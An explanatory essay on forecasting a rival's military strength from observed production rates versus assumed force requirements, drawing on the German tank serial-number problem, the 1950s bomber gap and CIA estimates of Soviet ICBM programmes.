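# Estimating a rival's capability from production rates or from assumed requirements

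## Two ways to estimate what a rival will have

Analysts can forecast a rival's future strength, whether in bombers, warheads or computers, in two ways. The first is to count what the rival has, find out how fast it is making more, and add the expected production to the current stock. The second is to assume what the rival wants to be able to do, work out how much equipment that would take, and suppose that the rival will acquire it. American intelligence agencies used both methods on the Soviet Union during the Cold War, sometimes in the same document, and the results often disagreed. Analysts who study China's nuclear arsenal or the chips held by rival AI developers now face the same choice.

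### What an intelligence estimate is

An intelligence estimate is a written judgement about something its writers cannot know for certain, such as the size of a foreign air force in three years' time. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, wrote that estimating is "what you do when you do not know", in an essay reprinted in CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*. He pictured a good estimate as a pyramid, in which the writer starts from a base of facts that hardly anyone would dispute and reasons upward to an apex, the answer to the reader's question. Kent also described dishonest estimates, in which the writer picks the apex first and builds downward until the argument meets whatever facts there are. An analyst who forecasts from a rival's assumed purpose may be entirely honest, and usually states the assumption openly,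 but also starts from something nobody has observed.

The best-known documents of this sort are the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which set out the agreed judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question. The United States was the first country to set up a permanent bureaucracy for such work, according to Steury (1996), a CIA historian. One reason was that two world wars had persuaded American strategists that a country's strength lay more in its fully mobilised war economy than in its standing forces, so analysts had to study steel and assembly lines as well as regiments.

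The Office of National Estimates produced the first NIE in 1950. Steury describes a system in which the agencies, including the intelligence arms of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force, sent in contributions on their own subjects, and a board of ten to fifteen senior officers turned these into a draft. Representatives of each agency then met, often several times, to argue over the wording. These meetings settled most disagreements. If one remained, the dissenting agency recorded its objection under its chief's name, generally in a footnote, and the main text kept the judgement of the Director of Central Intelligence rather than a majority vote or an average. Where the agencies disagreed about a number, the footnotes therefore contain rival forecasts, each attributed to an agency, and Steury considers them as much a part of the final judgement as the main text.

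Kay Oliver, then the CIA's chief historian, notes in the foreword to Steury's volume that some readers suspected that the search for agreement produced "lowest common denominator" papers, and preferred the sharper work of single agencies.

The institutions that produce estimates have changed since then, but the principle has changed much less. As of April 2026, the U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* section makes a council of senior analysts and outside experts, under the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for producing NIEs, which must include the alternative views of individual agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes steps that would have been familiar to Kent: terms of reference that fix the questions, a draft, a long round of coordination, and a final review by the agency heads.

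### Stock, rate, capability, intention

Four words do most of the work in these forecasts, and mixing them up causes a good share of the trouble.

A stock is the number of things a rival has on a given date. The count has to specify which things it includes, since a missile that has left the factory may not yet be on launcher, meaning in place and able to be fired. A production rate is the number of things made per month or year. If two rivals each have 100 aircraft today, but one has closed its assembly line and the other builds ten a month, then in three years the first will still have 100 and the second will have 460.

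The idea of a capability came from military staffs, and Abbot Smith, a historian who sat on Kent's board, adapted it for national estimates in 1956. His *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence* defines a capability as a course of action within a foreign country's power which, if carried out, would affect the security of the United States. Smith separated this from prediction. An analyst can study what a country can do with some rigour, because it depends on troops, plants and distances, but judging what it will do rests on "knowledge, judgment, experience, divination, and luck". He also distinguished a gross capability, which ignores any opposition, from a net one, which allows for it. A count of bombers helps an analyst estimate the gross capability, but estimating how many would get through the air defences, which is part of the net capability, needs a separate calculation.

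An intention is what a rival means to do, and no analyst can leave it out entirely. Smith gave the example of Iceland, which Britain could certainly have conquered, to the detriment of American interests. Estimators ignored the possibility because the conquest would have served no British purpose. Ruling out courses of action this way saves a great deal of work, but Smith wanted it done with care because objectives change and countries often pursue several that conflict. He thought an analyst should be very sure that an objective is genuine and will govern what the country does.

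A rival's future stock depends on both its capability, which limits how much it could build by a given year, and what its leaders want. Kent, looking back in the CIA collection on the early estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles, remembered not knowing whether the Soviets were able to build the missiles or how large a force they would wish to deploy. The two methods of forecasting differ mainly in which of these unknowns the analyst estimates from evidence and which the analyst assumes.

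### The two methods in numbers

A production-based projection adds expected output to what the rival already has:

**future stock = present stock + production over the period − losses**

If the rate stays constant, production over the period is the monthly rate times the number of months. Losses include accidents, retirements and anything else that takes a unit out of service.

A requirements-based projection begins with a list of tasks:

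**required force = sum, over all tasks, of the units needed for each task**

This second formula does not include a date or a production rate. It becomes a forecast only if the analyst also claims that the rival shares the assumed purpose and will have built the required force by a certain year. The number of weapons a rival is believed to be aiming for is called its force goal, and a requirements-based projection uses the calculated requirement as that goal.

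Take an invented rival with 100 bombers, whose one factory completes two a month. After three years, with no losses, it will have 100 + (2 × 36) = 172. A second analyst, looking at the same country, assumes that its leaders want to be able to destroy 60 airfields and 20 naval bases in a single attack. At four aircraft for each airfield and three for each naval base, that takes 240 + 60 = 300. If the rival gets there in equal steps over the three years, the forecasts part like this:

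| Time from now | Production-based projection | Requirements-based projection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 year | 124 | 167 | 43 |
| 2 years | 148 | 233 | 85 |
| 3 years | 172 | 300 | 128 |

To reach 300 on time, the factory would have to average about 5.6 aircraft a month, nearly three times its present rate. At two a month, the rival would need eight years and four months. Long before the three years are up, observers could check whether the factory has sped up or a second one has opened. If neither has happened, the larger forecast is doubtful. One slow year would not be enough to reject it, since a rival that meant to have 300 might spend that year tooling up and make up the shortfall later.

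Both totals depend on their inputs. If observers know only that the rival builds between one and three aircraft a month, the production-based estimate ranges from 136 to 208. Losses of four aircraft a year would lower the central figure from 172 to 160. The requirements-based estimate rises from 300 to 400 if only three-quarters of the bombers are fit to fly on any given day. It falls to 180, close to the first analyst's 172, if the rival's planners would accept two aircraft for each airfield instead of four.

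The two estimates use different kinds of input. Better photographs of the factory would narrow the range for the production rate, but they wouldn't show whether the rival's planners want four aircraft for each airfield. The first analyst also makes an implicit assumption about those planners, that they will keep wanting two aircraft a month for three years. If they change their minds, a production-based projection can be badly wrong, and an analyst who thought only about the assembly line would have no reason to expect the error.

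### Two meanings of "requirement"

The word "requirement" is also used in a quite different kind of reasoning, where it means what the rival must already have to do work that somebody has observed. In the example above, it meant what the rival would need for a future aim.

Suppose listeners record 1,200 flights a month from the same rival's bomber bases, and experience with similar aircraft suggests that each one makes at most ten flights a month. Then at least 120 aircraft must be flying, and the count of 100 is too low. This calculation depends on the figure of ten, not on what the rival wants. If each aircraft actually makes fifteen flights a month, 80 would be enough, and the count of 100 could be right.

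This second calculation is a measurement that rests on assumptions, which an analyst can test, for instance by following a few individual aircraft for a month. It gives a minimum, because bombers that stay in hangars don't appear in the flight records. An estimate of what the rival would need for a future aim is a guess about its purpose. It gives neither a minimum nor a maximum, because the rival may settle for less than the task requires or buy more for unrelated reasons.

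Observed work and assumed aims also enter a forecast at different places. Observed flights correct the estimate of the present stock, which improves the starting point of a production-based projection. If the rival has 120 bombers today instead of 100, the three-year figure becomes 192. An assumed aim supplies the end point. When researchers infer how many AI chips a company must be running from the computing work they see it do, they are making a demand-side estimate, which is based on observed work. It has little in common with a forecast of the chips the company would need to fulfil its ambitions, though people describe both as what the company "needs".

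### One document, both methods

CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), usually known as NIE 11-8-59, shows the two methods side by side. It covers the long-range bombers and missiles that the Soviet Union would have over the next four years or so. The 59 in its number stands for 1959, but the US Intelligence Board, the committee of agency heads, approved the text on 9 February 1960.

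The estimate acknowledges early on that its authors had no direct intelligence of Soviet intentions or programmes for these forces. They judged the Soviet goal for intercontinental missiles partly by calculating how many missiles various purposes would require, and then set out what an assumed assembly plant could deliver. For heavy bombers they started from the aircraft in service and a factory that seemed to be finishing one or two a month, but the Army and the Air Force still dissented in opposite directions. The Air Force also dissented on missiles, forecasting a much larger force than the main text. Its footnote records general agreement that Soviet industry could build that many, so the agencies disagreed here about Soviet intentions and hardly at all about capability.

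The same CIA document shows how easy it is to confuse the two senses of "requirement". The agencies believed that a shorter-range missile, the SS-4, which could reach 700 nautical miles, had been available since 1956. They could not judge how many the Soviets were producing, and they had identified no unit equipped with it, though there were signs of deployment to East Germany. They still estimated a stock of about 150 missiles in mid-1959, based on the time that had passed and on assumed Soviet requirements. A reader could easily mistake this estimate of the current stock for a count or an inference from observed activity, but it came largely from an assumption about what the Soviets were aiming for.

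An analyst can guard against this by working in a fixed order. The analyst first counts the rival's present stock and production rate, correcting them where possible by the work the rival's equipment is seen to do. The analyst then makes two projections, one from production and one from requirements, and it helps to make each without looking at the other. Kent described estimators who took a "clandestine peep ahead" at the conclusion, disliked it, and reworked the argument to reach a more comfortable one. The analyst compares the two numbers only after writing both down, and asks what would have to happen, at which factory and by when, for the larger one to come true. Some years later, when somebody can count what the rival actually built, that number can be compared with the two forecasts.

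## Measuring current stocks and production rates

Rivals rarely publish their stocks or production rates, so analysts infer both from captured equipment, the factories they can observe and the weapons rivals display.

An error in the estimated production rate usually does more harm than an error in the estimated stock, because its effect grows with the length of the projection while the effect of a stock error stays the same.

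### Serial numbers

Manufacturers often number their products in order, and someone who sees a few of the numbers can estimate how many products have been made. Statisticians call this the German tank problem, after Allied estimates of German tank production in the Second World War. Suppose a rival numbers its tanks from 1 up to an unknown total N, and five captured tanks carry the numbers 14, 23, 37, 48 and 60. The rival has made at least 60 tanks, and probably more, since the five captured tanks are unlikely to include the last one made.

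The gaps between the numbers suggest how many more. Call the highest number seen m and the number of items seen k. Of the numbers from 1 to m, the analyst has seen k and not seen m − k. The unseen ones fall into k gaps, one in front of each number seen, so the average gap is (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1. If the captures are random, the gap above the highest number should be about as large as the gaps below it. Adding one average gap to m gives the estimate:

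**N = m + m/k − 1**

In the example the gaps are 13, 8, 13, 10 and 11, which average 11, so the estimate is 60 + 11 = 71.

Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021) derive the same formula more rigorously in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k tanks from N. The highest number is m in C(m − 1, k − 1) of these, because the other k − 1 tanks must come from the m − 1 lower numbers. The probability of each possible m is therefore C(m − 1, k − 1)/C(N, k). Multiplying each m by its probability and adding up the results gives the average highest number, k(N + 1)/(k + 1). For 71 tanks and five captures this is 5 × 72/6 = 60, as it should be. Solving for N, and using the observed m in place of the average, gives the formula above.

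For a true total of 71 tanks, the variance formula in *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (2018), (N − k)(N + 1)/(k(k + 2)), where N is the true total and k is the number captured, gives a standard deviation of about 12 with five captures and about 3 with twenty. The uncertainty is also lopsided. The total cannot be below 60, but even if it were 108, there would be about one chance in twenty that five random captures all had numbers of 60 or less.

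The formula estimates how many tanks the rival has ever made. The analyst must subtract losses to get the present stock, and needs dates to calculate a production rate. If the estimated total is 71 at the end of March and 131 at the end of August, the rival made 60 tanks in five months, or twelve a month.

The method also assumes that the serial numbers start at 1 and that every tank is equally likely to be captured. The first assumption is easy to relax. Clark and colleagues give a version for an unknown starting number, s(1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1, where s is the spread between the lowest and highest numbers seen. In the example, s is 46 and the estimate is 68. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) extends the problem to a rival with several factories. Unequal chances of capture are harder to handle, and Simon (2023) notes in *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem*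 that the usual calculation of uncertainty leaves them out. For instance, if the newest tanks are still in depots, the highest number at the front will lag behind production and the estimate will be too low.

### What the markings on German equipment revealed

The Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy in London began to analyse German markings in early 1943. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes the two main methods Allied analysts had used until then to estimate total output. One was to extrapolate pre-war production using British or American experience. The other was to estimate the size of the German army and apply standard tables of the equipment it would need, thus inferring present output from requirements. Neither method worked well. Agents and prisoners supplied so many contradictory reports about individual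 plants that an analyst could find support for any output rate, and usually chose one that seemed reasonable.

The division started with tyres because British experts had already recorded the markings on about 2,000 of them. Each tyre carried its maker's name, a serial number and a two-letter date code. Some codes were simple; the firm Fulda, for example, used the letters of "Fulda Munster" for the twelve months. Because many of the tyres came from aircraft shot down over Britain, aircraft tyres made up almost 60% of the sample, compared with only 15% of German output. The analysts therefore treated them separately from truck tyres. Their later estimate for early 1943 was 175,500 tyres a month. The average in German records for that year was 186,100, whereas Allied agencies using other methods had estimated between 900,000 and 1.2 million.

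Tank production was harder to estimate. The analysts collected about 1,200 chassis numbers, most of them from captured documents such as log books and repair records. The numbers ran in separate bands for each type of tank, and each model began at a new block of 100, even if the previous block was only partly used. Anyone who applied the simple formula would have counted the unused numbers as tanks.

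Ruggles and Brodie describe how the analysts corrected for blocks of serial numbers that the Germans had not filled. If the Germans had used all hundred numbers in every block, about a quarter of the sample should have fallen in each quarter of the block. For the Mark II tank, 42% fell in the lowest quarter and 10% in the highest, and from this decline the analysts worked out how much of each block the Germans had used. They later found that gearbox numbers ran in one or two unbroken series, so they could update the estimate from a single new tank.

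The first tank report concluded that Germany had built no more than 14,000 tanks in all, when the accepted figure was about 40,000. Ruggles and Brodie compared the estimates of monthly output with German records after the war:

| Month | Actual output (German records) | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
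| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimate was 39% too high for June 1940 but within 10% of the records for the other two months. The conventional estimates were between four and a half and eight times too high. The comparison slightly favors the serial-number analysts, who were looking back from 1943 or later, while the conventional figures come from a document of August 1942, but hindsight can hardly explain errors that large.

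German security measures did little to obstruct this work. After 1940 the manufacturers replaced their names with three-letter codes, but they left the serial numbers in order. Krupp's plant at Magdeburg filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped the code on them, which made the plant easy to identify. A more careful rival could skip numbers to make its output look larger, start a second series to make it look smaller, or number its equipment at random to defeat the method.

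Gaps in the Allies' collection caused larger errors. Field teams neglected assault guns in favour of tanks, and the estimates of assault gun production were 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943. The first report on the V-2 rocket put the minimum built at 670, when the Germans had built 1,900. The Germans had used many early rockets in tests and numbered them in a separate series, so those numbers never appeared on the rockets that fell on England and Belgium. Later V-2 estimates were off by at most 17%.

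### Inferring output from the factory

If analysts have no equipment to examine, they can study the plant that makes it. They usually find a similar factory whose output they know and adjust for the differences. Suppose a familiar plant with 100,000 square metres of assembly floor completes ten bombers a month on one shift. A rival's plant with half the floor area might complete five on one shift and up to ten on two. Aerial photographs show the size of the building but not the number of shifts, so an error about shifts can double or halve the estimate. Even with the right number of shifts, the calculation gives only what the plant could make. Its actual output may be lower because it is short of parts or is making something else.

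Analysts can also count the aircraft on the apron, the paved area where they wait for test flights and delivery. If output is steady, the number waiting equals the monthly output multiplied by the number of months each aircraft waits. Six aircraft that each wait one month imply an output of six a month. If they each wait three months because their engines are late, the same six imply only two a month. Analysts therefore need repeated photographs to tell whether a crowded apron reflects high output or delays.

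Ruggles and Brodie describe a wartime estimate from plant capacity that came very close to the true figure. Shortly before the Normandy landings, Allied army intelligence heard rumours that Germany was building Mark V (Panther) tanks in large numbers. The analysts had two captured Panthers, each with 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried the number of its mould. On the first tank, every tyre came from one plant. The mould numbers ran only from 1 to 9, and each appeared at least three times, so the plant evidently had nine moulds.

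The second tank had tyres from three makers. In a sample of about twenty from one maker, the highest mould number was 77, so the tank formula gives 77 + 77/20 − 1, or about 80 moulds. British wheel makers told the analysts how many tyres a mould could produce. After allowing for replacements, the analysts estimated production of 270 Panthers a month by February 1944, assuming that tank assembly kept up with the full capacity of the moulds. A second estimate, based on the ratio of moulds to output for other German tanks, was similar. Actual production that month was 276.

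The same kind of reasoning failed for the V-1 flying bomb. The numbering of complete bombs was too complicated to interpret from the small sample, so the analysts counted components and assumed that assembly kept pace. They estimated 18,000 bombs for June and July 1944, when the Germans had probably finished no more than 6,000. Sheet metal for the final assembly had run short, and that shortage limited total output. The analysts knew that the Germans were launching far fewer bombs than the estimate implied, but could not explain the difference until after the war.

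A rival can make its factory look busier than it is by leaving the same aircraft parked outside for months, or make itself look weaker by moving production to a plant nobody is watching. Missing coverage can also cause errors in either direction, because an undiscovered factory makes the estimate too low and an undiscovered shortage makes it too high.

### The bomber gap

American analysts in the early 1950s had much less evidence about Soviet bombers. They had no captured aircraft to examine and very few sources inside the Soviet Union. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a later history of these estimates, describes a military that was almost invisible except on occasions the Soviet authorities controlled, such as the annual parades. At the 1954 May Day parade, the Soviets showed a new four-engined jet bomber, which the Americans called the Bison and thought comparable to their own B-52.

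The Bison appeared again at the Aviation Day flypast in Moscow in 1955. According to the CIA history, the same ten aircraft seem to have flown around the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers concluded that at least 20 were operational. Analysts then applied the usual allowance for aircraft under repair and reached a possible total of 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons that existed. The deception doubled the number, and the analysts' allowance doubled it again. That allowance was sensible for an ordinary day, but not for a parade to which the Soviets had apparently sent every Bison they had.

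The count also affected beliefs about the production rate. If the factory had taken a year to build the aircraft, ten aircraft would mean a rate of less than one a month, and 40 would mean more than three a month. The analysts saw signs of a crash programme, and other evidence seemed to support this. In July 1955 the Soviets displayed three examples of a second heavy bomber, the turboprop Bear, which also appeared to be in regular production.

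A 1954 estimate had projected about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. The March 1956 NIE, reprinted in the CIA history, put 40 Bisons and 35 Bears in service at the start of that year and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. It also projected that the Soviets would produce about 700 Bisons and 460 Bears by then, which would require building about 16 Bisons and 10 or 11 Bears a month for three and a half years.

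The flypast cannot explain the whole error. Even if only ten of the 40 Bisons existed, correcting the starting figure would have taken just 30 aircraft off the forecast of 400. Most of the error came from the assumed production rate, which rested partly on an assumption about Soviet aims. The estimate stated that current evidence was incomplete and that it also relied on a judgement of how Soviet leaders would see their future requirements. It also warned against confidence that the Soviets would have these forces by 1959.

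Better evidence arrived within months. The U-2, an American high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* describes counting Bisons at military airfields as one purpose of that flight. By 10 July American aircraft had photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and none had any Bisons.

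The photographs were strong evidence against a large Bison force spread across the country, but much weaker evidence against a small one in a few places. The March estimate had listed about 25 home bases for long-range bombers, so the flights covered little more than a third of them at best. If the Soviets kept all their Bisons at two of 25 bases, nine bases picked at random would miss both about four times in ten. If the Bisons were spread over ten bases, the chance of missing them all would be about one in 400. The photographs also couldn't show how many aircraft the factory was making, as the Cold War Museum acknowledges.

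A rival can exploit the limits of photographic coverage by moving aircraft or keeping them under cover when it expects a reconnaissance flight. When it does neither, incomplete coverage still tends to make a count too low, whereas the flypast had made it too high.

The photographs soon affected policy. *Metz, France*, an online account of the flights, credits them with allowing the White House to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s. In November 1956 the CIA began to issue new figures for Bison production based on the photographs, but without revealing their source, and the public controversy continued. In 1957 the analysts found evidence that the Soviets were developing in-flight refuelling. This strengthened the belief in a powerful bomber force, although it concerned the bombers' range and not their number. According to the CIA history, estimates of heavy bomber production remained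 much too high until the end of that year, and projections came close to reality only in 1958.

The NIE approved in February 1960 recorded what had become of the programme:

| | Forecast of March 1956 for mid-1959 | Estimate of February 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Bisons produced | 700 | about 115 by mid-1959 |
| Bears produced | 460 | about 60, production ended |
| Bisons in operational units | 400 | about 80 |
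| Bears in operational units | 300 | about 40 |

Bison output had been low and irregular, and in the autumn of 1959 it seemed to be one or two a month. The agencies still disagreed about how many heavy bombers would follow, but the huge force forecast in 1956 had not appeared. The CIA document attributes some of the delays to faults in the aircraft. It also reports signs that the Soviets had intended large-scale production and then changed their minds, because the bombers disappointed them, American air defences were improving and Soviet missiles looked more promising. If so, the analysts of 1955 and 1956 may have been partly right about the Soviet plan, even though they were wrong about how many aircraft the factories were producing.

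Even the 1960 figures may have been quite inaccurate. The later CIA history says that the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in total and kept about 100 Bears in service throughout the Cold War.

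## Projecting forces from production capacity

To forecast a rival's forces from a production rate, an analyst has to decide when production began, how quickly the plant reached its full rate, whether other plants will also make the weapon, and how many finished weapons will enter service. American intelligence agencies went through these steps for the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of February 1960, in enough detail for a reader to redo the calculations.

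### From one plant to a missile force

The agencies assumed that a single large assembly plant delivered its first production missile early in the last quarter of 1959. They assumed the plant was already making three missiles a month, because it had built the test missiles, and would reach 15 a month a year later.

If output rises steadily from a starting rate s to a peak rate p over b months, and then stays at the peak, total production after T months is:

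**output = b × (s + p)/2 + p × (T − b)**

In the 21 months from October 1959 to mid-1961, the plant would make 108 missiles in the first year, at 9 a month, and 135 in the next nine months, at 15 a month, for a total of 243. In the CIA document, the first year's output is about 100 and the total is 230. If the plant had run at 15 a month from the first day, it would have made 315, so the gradual start reduces output by 72 missiles, or nearly five months of full production.

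The agencies subtracted some of these missiles to allow for test firings, training, major maintenance and ordinary losses, which left 175 with operational units. They also assumed that only about three-quarters of those would be serviceable at any moment, and that the Soviets would build launchers only for the serviceable ones. This left 140 on launchers, or about six for every ten produced.

The agencies drew up another schedule with two plants:

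| | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plant: produced | 60 | 230 | 410 | 560 |
| One plant: with operational units | 50 | 175 | 325 | 450 |
| One plant: on launcher | 35 | 140 | 250 | 350 |
| Two plants: produced | 60 | 350 | 550 | 700 |
| Two plants: with operational units | 50 | 270 | 450 | 560 |
| Two plants: on launcher | 35 | 200 | 350 | 450 |

The official forecast for mid-1961 was 140 to 200 missiles on launcher. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history of these estimates by Parkinson and Potter, points out that the low end was the output of one plant and the high end the output of two.

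The allowances made between the factory and the launcher can change the estimate as much as the production rate does. In the June 1961 NIE, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (CIA), the agencies assumed that total production would be 50% larger than operational needs, that two months' output would be on its way to the units, and that the Soviets would keep three missiles for every two launchers. Applied to the one-plant total of 230, these allowances leave 153 missiles for operational use. About 30 of those would be in transit, and the remaining 123 would supply 82 launchers instead of 140. The agencies admitted they had little evidence for the ratios in the Soviet programme.

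### Starting dates and second plants

A small error in the assumed starting date has a large effect on the projection. The agencies calculated that if the Soviets had their first ten or so missiles ready for use three months earlier than assumed, 25 to 50 more could be on launcher by mid-1961. A plant that starts three months earlier still has a slow first year, but it then has three more months at its peak rate. One plant would produce 45 more missiles in that time, of which about 27 would be on launcher. The two-plant programme had a combined peak of 25 a month, so it would produce 75 more, with about 43 on launcher. The agencies noted that delivery delays or production trouble could cancel the gain.

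In the table the second plant adds only 120 missiles by mid-1961, about half of what the first one makes, because it starts later. The delay is six to nine months in the main text of the CIA document and six to twelve in an annex. Only one plant could benefit from having built the test missiles. The Soviets would probably let that plant solve the problems of series production before asking another to copy it, so that both didn't have to solve them at the same time. For some much larger hypothetical programmes the agencies assumed that every plant started together, but acknowledged that the Soviets would almost certainly not do this.

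They had a precedent in the Badger, a Soviet medium bomber built at three plants:

| Plant | Production began | Peak monthly rate | Months to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazan | August 1953 | 20 | 8 |
| Kuybyshev | June 1954 | 15 | 14 |
| Voronezh | January 1955 | 10 | 12 |

The Kuybyshev plant started ten months after Kazan, and Voronezh seven months after Kuybyshev. If each plant built up steadily from zero, the three would have made about 740 Badger bombers by January 1956. If they had all started in August 1953, the total would have been about 1,060, so an analyst who ignored the delays would have overestimated output by more than 40%. Treating the first plant as typical would also have led to an overestimate, because Kazan reached the highest rate of the three in the shortest time.

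The assumptions about missiles fit this record fairly well. The assumed build-up of 12 months lies between the 8 and 14 months for the bomber plants, and the assumed peak of 15 a month matches the middle of their three peak rates. But the record of bomber plants is weak evidence of how fast a different factory can make a new type of large rocket.

### The scarcest input

A missile is of no use without a launcher to fire it from and a crew trained to operate it. Whichever of these is in shortest supply sets the size of the force:

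**missiles on launcher = the smallest of (serviceable missiles, finished launchers, trained crews)**

In 1960 the agencies thought launch sites and crews would limit the Soviets more than missiles would. Missiles made up only 10–15% of the initial cost of a working force. Most of the money and effort went into launch pads, guidance stations, fuel storage, housing and other facilities, which construction teams had to build in many distant places at once. The crews would number 8,000 to 11,000 by mid-1961, a small part of the Soviet armed forces, but many needed special training that had to finish at the same time as the sites.

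The number of launchers under construction equals the number finished each month times the months each one takes to build. The two-plant programme needed about 13 launchers a month at its peak. An unprotected launcher took six to nine months, so between 78 and 117 would be under construction at any time. The CIA document gives up to 100 for the second half of 1960. Launchers hardened against blast would take 15 to 18 months, so the Soviets would need about 195 to 234 under construction at once.

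The agencies named launch sites as the limit but didn't base the forecast on them. They scheduled just enough launchers to hold the serviceable missiles and assumed that these would be built in time, so the number of missile plants still determined the forecast.

In 1961 they projected the force from launcher construction instead of missile production. They again assumed a single factory, this time reaching 10 to 15 missiles a month after an 18-month build-up, and calculated that it would have made 200 to 300 missiles by the middle of that year, a range that includes the earlier figure of 230. But they now judged that missile manufacture "ceases to be a pace-setting factor" once a production line is running. A launch complex took 18 to 24 months to bring into service, and they estimated that the Soviets could finish 50 to 100 launchers a year. The CIA estimate has 50–100 launchers in mid-1961,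 100–200 in mid-1962, and 200–400 in mid-1964. The estimate for mid-1961 fell by half or more, although the assumed output of missiles had hardly changed.

Working from the slowest input can also give an upper limit for the coming year. If a launcher takes at least 18 months to build, any launcher that will be ready within a year must already be under construction, so an analyst who could see every site would only have to count them. The American agencies were far from seeing every site in 1961. They had examined about 100 suspected areas and kept about a dozen under consideration, but had confirmed none. They had often needed a year, and sometimes two, to learn the size of earlier Soviet construction programmes.

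By October 1963, analysts had much better evidence. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of that month, they had identified 18 complexes with about 220 launchers and thought 105 to 120 of the launchers were in operation. They could therefore expect another 100 to 115 to come into operation at sites they already knew about, without making any assumption about factories.

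But the slowest input can speed up. At the Soviet test range, each of the first two launch areas took about two years to build, while a simpler pair of pads begun in 1959 probably took 12 to 18 months. If the Soviets had adopted the simpler design everywhere, an upper limit based on the older construction times would have been too low.

### How much of this anyone had observed

The agencies based the rates in these schedules on actual and planned American practice, adjusted for what they knew or assumed about Soviet industry. Nobody had watched a factory at work, although the schedules look like records of observed output. The agencies derived their maximum for a single plant, 25 missiles a month, from the industrial demands of building a rocket comparable to the American Titan.

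A later NIE from 1960, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, reports that an exhaustive review had failed to establish any production rate or find an operational launch site away from the test range. The agencies still believed that series production had begun, because of the time since the first tests in 1957, the general success of those tests, the faster pace of firings since early 1959, and a claim by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that production was starting. This evidence is much stronger support for the existence of a production line than for any particular number of missiles a month. By June 1961 the analysts had narrowed the search to a few large factories and considered the city of Kuybyshev the most likely location, but they still could not identify the plant making the missiles.

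The forecast was very sensitive to the production rate, which the agencies could not observe. If the plant reached only 10 missiles a month after a year, the formula gives 168 missiles by mid-1961 instead of 243. If it reached 25 a month in the same time, the formula gives 393. The same arithmetic was much more trustworthy for bombers. The 1961 CIA estimate describes the evidence on bomber production and bomber units as good in both quantity and quality, so the agencies could project those forces from a reasonably firm base.

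CIA analysts also used American experience to test the large forecasts. US contractors told them what it took to deploy missiles in the United States. Roland Inlow, who led the agency's missile branch, used this information to work out that a Soviet programme of about 500 operational missiles would involve up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Parkinson and Potter recount that the analysts could explain why they had seen no launch sites, since aircraft had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, but could not explain why such a huge effort had left no other signs.

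The agencies disagreed about how much weight to give this absence of evidence. The Air Force held that American intelligence was missing the evidence. The Army dissented in the opposite direction in the NIE of August 1960, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, arguing that much of the direct evidence was negative and that setting it aside as insufficient led to overestimates. The Air Force's argument was reasonable while coverage was poor, but it was weaker for a large force than for a small one, because more construction is harder to hide. The Army turned out to be much closer to the truth, since the Soviets had four launchers in mid-1961.

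### Typical errors and their direction

Forecasts are too high when analysts treat a plant's capacity as its output. Plant No. 88 near Moscow, which designed and built the test missiles, had grown considerably by 1961. The agencies thought the plant was probably using the new space for research on a variety of missiles, as it had in the past, although they could not rule out some ICBM production there.

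Capacity is still worth estimating as long as the analyst keeps it separate from the forecast. The State Department's intelligence chief made this argument in his 1961 dissent. He thought the Soviets probably had 75 to 125 launchers, but could have had as many as 200 if they had started building in late 1957 and worked vigorously. He wanted the estimate to include both figures because officials planning American defences needed to know what they could not rule out.

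Another common mistake is to extend growth beyond the point where it stops. In the one-plant schedule, the monthly rate rises by one missile every month for a year. An analyst who assumed that it would keep rising would have projected about 1,150 missiles by mid-1963, twice the 560 in the schedule. The opposite mistake is to treat the slow early rate as permanent. An analyst who assumed a constant three a month would have projected only 63 missiles by mid-1961. An analyst can't tell from a few months of output figures whether a plant is still building up or has reached its peak, and so needs other evidence, such as the size of the workforce or the record of similar plants.

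In August 1960, the Air Force preferred a forecast in which the Soviet programme reached 700 launchers in mid-1963, and wanted to continue that programme's rates of increase through 1965, "lacking contradictory information". The other agencies declined to forecast missile numbers beyond 1963 because too much might change. The main forecast of February 1960 had assumed that production would largely level off. Two plants at 25 missiles a month would have raised the total from 350 in mid-1961 to 950 in mid-1963, but the agencies listed only 700. The difference of 250 missiles reflected a judgement about Soviet plans, since the plants could have gone on producing.

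Analysts can disagree in this way even about a well-observed production line. Adding two Bisons a month for a year and a half to the 120 or so heavy bombers in service at the start of 1960 gives 156, and the agencies forecast about 150 for mid-1961. The Army objected that annual Bison output had been falling since 1957 and that the forecast made no allowance for losses among the 40 Bears, which by then would have been out of production for more than four years. The Army expected 115 bombers in mid-1961 and 75 by mid-1963. The Air Force expected production of two or more a month to continue, and forecast 200 by mid-1964.

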